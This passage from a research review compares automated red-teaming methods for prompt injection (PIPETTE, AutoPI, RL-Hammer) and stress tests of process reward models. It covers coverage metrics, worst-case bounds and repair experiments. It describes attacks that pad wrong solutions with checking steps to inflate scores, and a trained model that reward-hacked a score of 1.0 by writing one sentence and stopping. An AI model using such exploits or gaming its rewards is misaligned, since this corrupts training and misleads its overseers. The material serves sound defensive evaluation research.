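3. A language model names and describes each component, and the program merges near-duplicates. These components form the dictionary.
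4. For a new attack, the program finds the entries that best reproduce its explanation. Another language model rates, from 1 to 5, how completely they account for the attack.

The second step minimises

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

X contains the explanations, D contains the dictionary entries, and Γ contains the weights that combine entries into explanations. The penalty α keeps most of the weights at zero, so each explanation uses only a few entries. Two entries can represent an attack that combines two strategies, whereas QDRT's grid puts that attack in one cell.

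The program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1 and calls it the explainability score, ES. The attacker then earns

coverage reward = success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. The two sentences about permission should get nearly the same explanation. Once the dictionary contains that strategy, each has an ES close to 1 and earns almost nothing. A successful attack with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however unusual it is, which removes the incentive to write gibberish.

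The attacker also gets the ordinary reward for success. The program standardises the two rewards separately before adding them, because differences in the all-or-nothing success reward could otherwise outweigh smaller differences in coverage.

### Why the dictionary keeps old entries

If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one strategy outside it and earn the coverage reward by repeating that strategy for the rest of training. If the program rebuilt the dictionary only from recent attacks, the attacker could use strategy A until A entered the dictionary, switch to B until B replaced A, and then return to A, which would count as new again.

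PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals from its old records plus new ones with a low ES. Keeping the old records means returning to A earns little. Leaving out well-explained new attacks stops thousands of copies of one strategy from crowding out the others.

### Did the other attackers stop finding strategies?

He and colleagues used the same measure to check whether RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding new strategies. After every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate method that imitates the formatting of a conversation. If the range of strategies were growing, the dictionary should explain the ChatInject attacks increasingly well.

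RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two measurements. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B.

The downward drift shows a weakness in the measure. Each dictionary was fitted to every earlier successful attack, so the collection could not have lost a strategy. Frequent strategies may instead have come to dominate the fitting, as He and colleagues suggest. The score therefore depends on how common a strategy is as well as on whether the attacker has found it. Clustering similarly dropped rare behaviours from Mattson and colleagues' swarms. The dictionary's failure to represent rare strategies could explain part of the plateau. The test also uses only one family of unfamiliar attacks, and the researchers have not compared the ratings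 behind ES with human judgements.

### Does variety produce a better defence?

He and colleagues trained agents to resist the attacks each attacker had collected, using reinforcement learning and imitation of what the agent does when no attack is present. They tested each agent on 40 new scenarios with three unfamiliar attack methods. The table shows the number of scenarios in which the most successful of the three attack methods worked.

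| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Successful attacks after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Successful attacks after imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Successful attacks after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
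| Successful attacks after imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected two-thirds more attacks than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but agents trained on PISmith's attacks by reinforcement learning were much easier to attack than those trained on RL-Hammer's. The other three differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer amount to one or two scenarios, so the comparison mainly shows that a larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence.

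PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in all four cases. It was also the largest, and the attackers sampled attacks in different ways. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that low strategy coverage alone caused the gap. Training on collections of equal size would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

An agent can also resist attacks by refusing to do its tasks. After imitation training on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2 to 29.9 per cent. PIPETTE therefore includes its own method of training the defender, which gives feedback on individual words as well as on the final result. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2 per cent of ordinary tasks.

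The complete system cut the success rate of the strongest search from 92.5 to 10 per cent on another model, GPT-OSS-20B. That search evolves attacks in a MAP-Elites grid and makes up to 248 attempts per scenario. The result reflects both the varied attacks and the new training method. A larger budget or a stronger model writing the attacks might succeed more often. PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original agent, so it can miss weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

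### Measuring against a fixed catalogue

AutoPI uses PIAtlas, a list compiled before the search starts that groups prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 narrower sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes an attack for every sub-technique in turn, then revises the failed attacks using another model's diagnosis. AutoPI requires no training. Coverage is the fraction of techniques with at least one success anywhere in the benchmark.

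Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers on 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, while PIMiner collects a library of strategies before it attacks. The success rates are for equal amounts of compute, including training. The technique counts come from runs that gave the competing methods larger budgets.

| Method | Scenarios with a success | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
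|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, going through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| AutoPI, refining one standard attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in nearly twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's pass through the catalogue, but with ten fewer techniques. A developer who chose it for its success rate alone would leave more techniques untested. The two AutoPI rows show the same trade-off within one system. Refining a strong standard attack succeeds more often, but 99 per cent of those successes keep one of that attack's original techniques.

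AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes attacks from the same catalogue used to measure them. The researchers reduced this problem by having a separate model label every successful attack from its text alone, with no information about which system wrote it or which technique it was meant to use.

They also compared equal numbers of successes, since a larger collection has more chances to include a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than in the full counts. Measured by embeddings, which need no catalogue, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios where the standard attack had failed, but PIMiner's were at least as varied over all scenarios.

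The ranking also changed on a benchmark of only 41 scenarios. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner typically combines about five techniques in one attack, so a few successes can cover many techniques, whereas AutoPI requests one at a time. These counts don't show that each technique works by itself, because a technique that appears only alongside others may not be what made the attack succeed.

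Damianakis and Psounis did not train an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so it is untested whether AutoPI's wider coverage would produce a better defence than the trained attackers' collections.

### What fixed and learned catalogues miss

A fixed catalogue makes different attackers comparable and prompts a search to try techniques that have never succeeded. Like any fixed grid, though, it has no place for a technique that its designers didn't anticipate. QDRT's judge, for example, would have to classify a new kind of attack as one of its 11 styles. A search can also miss a listed technique. Three techniques succeeded for AutoPI's competitors but not in AutoPI's own pass through the catalogue, perhaps partly because that pass stops at the first success in each scenario.

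A learned dictionary can include an unexpected strategy once an attack using it succeeds, but it can't direct the attacker to a strategy the attacker has never tried. The dictionary also depends on the model that writes the explanations. The attacker gets no coverage reward for a second strategy if the model describes it in the same words as the first, and can get the reward twice for one strategy that the model describes in two ways. Because each run builds its own dictionary, the number of entries is a poor basis for comparing attackers.

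Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), write that Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings. They say that Google has published neither its division of strategies nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how varied the resulting attacks are.

They also cite a Google result that illustrates the value of requiring a particular technique. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

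An engineer could combine the approaches by training attackers with a learned dictionary, then using a separate model to label each successful attack with a technique from a fixed catalogue. In the next round of training, the engineer could request the techniques that had no successes, as in QDRT. Successful attacks that fit no listed technique well would be candidates for new entries.

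## What does a well-filled archive prove about the system tested?

A test that searches every entry in a catalogue for successful attacks does not by itself show how badly the system can fail, whether it finds one for every entry or almost none at all. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, work out what the resulting archives can establish.

A process reward model gives a score between 0 and 1 to each step of a worked solution, such as the solution to a maths problem. Developers combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, which they use to pick the best of several answers from a language model or as the reward when training one. If some wrong solutions score higher than right ones, training can push the language model towards wrong solutions.

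Shihab and Afrin's search starts from correct solutions and looks for edits that make the answer wrong while raising the score. For such an edit, they define

gain = score after the edit − score before it

Every other edit has a gain of 0. An edit with a positive gain is an exploit. A program compares the final answer with the known one, so the search needs no judge model. The descriptor combines five kinds of edit, such as adding steps that seem to check the answer, with five edit sizes. MAP-Elites keeps the edit with the largest gain in each of the 25 cells. An earlier stress test, *EST-PRM* (2026), used edits that leave a solution's correctness unchanged, so a sound model's score should stay the same in that test but fall in this one.

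### Three kinds of coverage

Shihab and Afrin separate three quantities that people often call coverage:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search has tested at least one valid edit.
- Exploit coverage is the share of cells in which it has found an exploit.
- Robustness coverage is the share of cells for which, after repair, someone has established an upper limit on the gain of every possible edit in the cell.

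Only robustness coverage limits what can go wrong, and a search alone can't establish it. The severity of a cell is the largest gain from any edit that belongs in it. Since a search tests only some of those edits, the largest gain it finds is a lower bound on the severity. Suppose a cell contains 10,000 edits, ten of which are exploits. A search that tests 50 of them at random will miss all ten about 95 per cent of the time. A cell where the search found only a small gain is no more reassuring than an empty one, because a search that found a gain of 0.01 may have missed one of 0.5.

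A cell can also be empty because the test is broken. When Shihab and Afrin ran their search on the reward model Skywork-o1, their program could not read the model's step scores and recorded every score as zero, so the archive contained no exploits. They excluded the result, but someone who saw only the coverage figure might have called the model robust.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. The procedure must also usually find nothing on acceptable models. Suppose a search breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the search instead breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model,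 so it is weak evidence that the model tested is acceptable.

A fixed list of independent prompts supports a numerical limit. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 prompts draws a harmful reply, we can be 95 per cent confident that the harm rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57 per cent. The same calculation doesn't work for an adaptive search, because each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so Kaur counts a whole search as one trial. GPT-5-Mini's archive had no harmful cells after 15,000 queries, but this doesn't show that the model's harm rate is below 0.02 per cent, as 15,000 independent prompts with no harmful replies would. To get a second trial, the researchers would have to restart the search from scratch.

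Nor does an archive full of failures show how often they happen, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

### What the covered fraction can bound

Suppose an archive has 100 cells. After repair, an engineer establishes that no edit in 99 of them has a gain above 0.02. The remaining cell has a severity of 1, the highest possible. Shihab and Afrin prove that

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

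Here ρ is the robustness coverage and ε is the severity limit in the covered cells. U is the highest severity among the other cells before repair, and ζ is the largest increase in severity that the repair caused in any of those cells. The formula includes ζ because training a network to fix one weakness can make another worse. In the example, ρ is 0.99, ε is 0.02, U is 1 and ζ is 0, so the average severity is at most 0.0198 + 0.01 = 0.0298. The share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ, or 1 per cent.

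The worst severity is still 1. Repairing 99 per cent of the cells does not guarantee any reduction in the worst severity, let alone a 99 per cent reduction to 0.01. If all 100 cells had a severity of 1 before the repair, and the engineer repaired any 99 of them perfectly, the remaining cell would still have a severity of 1. The same argument works for any number of cells as long as one is left unrepaired.

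A low average is also less reassuring when real cases are spread unevenly across the cells. If 30 per cent of them fall in the unrepaired cell, the limit on average severity rises from 0.0298 to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.314. An attacker who finds that cell can also use it every time.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated the gap with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. A few regions were severe and most were harmless. They ran MAP-Elites for different numbers of evaluations and then simulated a repair by setting the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167. The highest severity before the repair was 1.

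| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.0000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.9542 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9542 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.6162 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.1490 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.0167 |

Between 55 and 82 per cent coverage, the search added more than 150 cells without reducing the worst remaining severity. At 96 per cent, that severity was 0.6162, whereas the tempting rule would predict about 0.04. The repair was perfect by construction, so the experiment checks the arithmetic but does not measure how well training repairs a real network.

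Researchers who test neural networks with software-testing methods have found a similar problem, though they measure coverage differently. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a study by Dong and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between test coverage and robustness.

### What a worst-case bound needs

To limit the worst case, an engineer has to know how far an untested attack can be from a tested one and how much the gain can change over that distance. Let L be a number such that two attacks a distance d apart differ in gain by at most L × d. Let r, the covering radius, be the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest tested one. If every tested attack has a gain of at most ε after repair, then

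worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

No possible attack gains more than ε + L × r, because every attack is within distance r of a tested one whose gain is at most ε, and the gain can rise by at most L × r between the two.

In the 100-cell example, suppose the severe attack lies 0.1 from the nearest repaired one. The gain rises from at most 0.02 to 1 over that distance, so L must be at least 9.8. The bound is then at least 0.02 + 9.8 × 0.1 = 1, which is correct but too high to rule out the severe attack. If the engineer could prove that L is only 0.5, the bound would be 0.07, and such a severe attack could not exist there.

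Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their archive for a real reward model. They set the distance between two cells to 1 if the kinds of edit differ, plus 0.25 for each level by which the sizes differ. They assumed repair would reduce ε to 0.02, and the largest value of L they observed was 0.46. Testing 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells left r at 1, because at least one kind of edit was still missing, so the bound stayed at 0.48. This is higher than the largest gain they had found before any repair. When they tested all 25 cells, r fell to 0 and the bound fell to 0.02.

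They don't present that 0.02 as a guarantee. Two edits in one cell can differ in wording and apply to different problems, so testing one edit per cell leaves most possible attacks untested. The true L may also be larger than any value they observed. A guarantee would need a distance between complete attacks, including the problem and the text, and a proven upper limit on L.

### Padding a wrong solution

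The main audit tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open reward model, on 107 correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The search tried 45 edits on each solution. It found 44 exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, with a largest gain of 0.294, when Shihab and Afrin averaged the step scores, and one exploit when they used the lowest step score instead.

Most of the exploits put a wrong answer in the solution and then added plausible checking steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and an edit adds m steps with an average score of ū, the average changes by

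m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄)

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.75. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.85, but the minimum stays at 0.3 because adding steps can never raise it. The minimum doesn't protect against every attack, since rewriting the weakest step can raise it.

The added steps don't have to argue for the wrong answer. A control experiment tested five simpler edits, each of which changed the final number and made one other change. The edit that added filler and the one that restated the goal produced all 47 exploits. The other three, which altered a number, dropped a step or swapped the terms of a calculation, produced none. *ScalePRM* (2025) found a related weakness during training. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, language models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps.

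The figure of 44 counts edits, many of them made to the same solution. About 17 per cent of the problems had at least one exploit, and only 3.7 per cent had one with a gain above 0.1. Counts were even more misleading for a second reward model, from RLHFlow. The search found 645 exploits and filled all 25 cells, so this model looks much worse than Qwen's by exploit coverage. But the largest gain was 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the largest gain for Qwen's model.

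On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, using the minimum instead of the average reduced the size of the exploits more than their number. The number found fell from 41 to 19, and the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

### A failure outside the grid

Taking the minimum left only one exploit among 4,815 edits on the school problems, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a much worse failure when they tested it with the same Qwen model in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, using only the reward model's score as its reward. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0 per cent. The language model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so no step lowered the score.

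Shihab and Afrin's search could not have found this failure, even if it had filled the grid more thoroughly, because all 25 cells contain edits to complete solutions and an edit without a readable final answer doesn't count as an exploit.

A different attack by Tiwari and colleagues had suggested that the Qwen model was robust. They searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the average score that a smaller Skywork model gave on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but slightly lowered the scores that the Qwen model gave. A developer who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen model was suitable for use in training.

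### What repaired the reward model

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen model on the exploits they had found. In an initial trial, a new search found one exploit where the original had found 44. They followed this with a stricter trial, in which they searched 53 problems, trained on the 20 exploits they found there, and ran the same search on the other 54 problems before and after training. For each exploit, the training penalty was

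max(0, score of edited solution − score of original + 0.10)

The penalty is zero only when the wrong solution scores at least 0.10 below the correct one. A second term keeps the scores of correct solutions close to their original values, because a model could otherwise avoid exploits by scoring everything low.

The researchers repeated the training for the same number of steps with attacks from other sources. The ranges cover two or three runs per source.

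| Source of training attacks | Problems with an exploit afterwards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 8 of 54 | 0.0212 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 of 54 | 0.0060–0.0092 |
| Random edits | 2 of 54 | 0.0043–0.0048 |
| Every cell in turn | 2 of 54 | 0.0042–0.0048 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 of 54 | 0.0048–0.0053 |
| Correct solutions only | 8 of 54 | 0.0212 |

Training on attacks helped, while training only on correct solutions changed nothing. Attacks from the archive were no better for training than attacks from other sources, and their average results were slightly worse. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came from training on attacks (adversarial fine-tuning), not from the archive's diversity. They defend the archive only as an organised record for auditing.

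The repair was also incomplete, since training on the archive only reduced the largest gain from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The retrained model ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both correct and incorrect solutions.

MAP-Elites had no advantage as a search method here either. With 45 tests per problem, random edits and a program that tried every cell each found exploits in 12 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites. A search that only maximised the gain found exploits in three. A program can try every cell of a 25-cell grid within 45 tests, so a grid with thousands of cells would be a fairer test of the algorithm.

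### What would show that diversity helps?

The repair experiment was a poor test of diversity because all 20 exploits in its training archive came from one kind of edit, padding with checking steps. The exploits differed in the amount of padding but shared one underlying weakness, so training on padded solutions from any source could have had the same effect. Shihab and Afrin had planned to train without one kind of edit and then test on it, but they held back the kind that produced every exploit and had nothing left to train on.

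Prompt-injection experiments give more reason to expect a benefit. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) added attacks from RL-Hammer to a set of standard training attacks. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, attacks like those in the training set succeeded less often, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. This is further evidence that adding attacks doesn't always improve a defence, but it doesn't show that the same number of varied attacks would have worked better.

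He and colleagues came closer to that comparison. PIPETTE's varied attacks produced the strongest defence, but PIPETTE had also collected the most attacks and broken the most training tasks. On Qwen3-4B it broke 71 per cent of them, against 69 per cent for PISmith and 33 per cent for RL-Hammer.

A better-controlled experiment would draw two training sets from one pool of successful attacks. Each set would have, say, 1,000 attacks of similar strength on the same tasks. One set would contain only versions of the most common strategy, and the other would contain 100 versions of each of ten strategies. The engineer would train several copies of the target on each set for the same number of steps, then attack all the copies with strategies that appear in neither set. If the copies trained on ten strategies resisted better without refusing more ordinary requests, the diversity of the training attacks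 would be the likely cause.

The final attacks can usefully be run as in *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on one method's attacks, tests it with another's, and records how many attacks succeed and how many distinct clusters the successful ones form. Testing every defence against every attacker prevents a method from looking good only because it supplied both the training attacks and the test.

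### What a test report should state

A report on an archive should describe the descriptor and the cells precisely enough for a reader to see which failures the grid cannot represent. It should give all three kinds of coverage separately. If nobody has established upper limits, robustness coverage is zero, however many cells the search visited. The report should also state the number of failures, their size and the threshold for counting one, since the RLHFlow archive would be empty at any threshold above 0.005.

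The budget should include the number of queries to the target and the number of independent runs. Kaur's reporting template also includes the unit of a trial, because a reader can easily mistake thousands of linked queries for thousands of trials. The report should show what other methods would find with the same budget: random search, a search for the single worst failure and, where the grid is small enough, a test of every cell.

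The report should name the judge and give its error rates. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If a fraction π of attacks really succeed, and the judge flags a fraction η of the real successes and φ of the failures, then

share of flagged attacks that are real = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

For simple pattern-matching judges, the paper puts η, the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, at about 0.9, and φ, the share of failed attacks that it flags, at about 0.3. If one attack in ten really succeeds, only 25 per cent of the flagged attacks are real. Cutting φ to 0.03 raises that to 77 per cent. A reader who knows only the number of flagged attacks can't tell these cases apart.

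After a repair, the report should include a fresh search against the new version, as Samvelyan and colleagues ran after fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, because replaying old attacks is not enough. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. An earlier attacker had beaten it by capturing a ring-shaped group of its stones. After KataGo trained on such positions, that attacker never won. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the defended program, using 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the original trick.

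A grid that sorted attacks by type would have put both versions in one cell, and that cell would have been marked as repaired once the original attack failed on replay. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence did not remove the weakness either. The final program usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against it with another attack on a ring-shaped group. The fresh search should therefore look for new variants inside repaired cells as well as for attacks in the rest of the grid.
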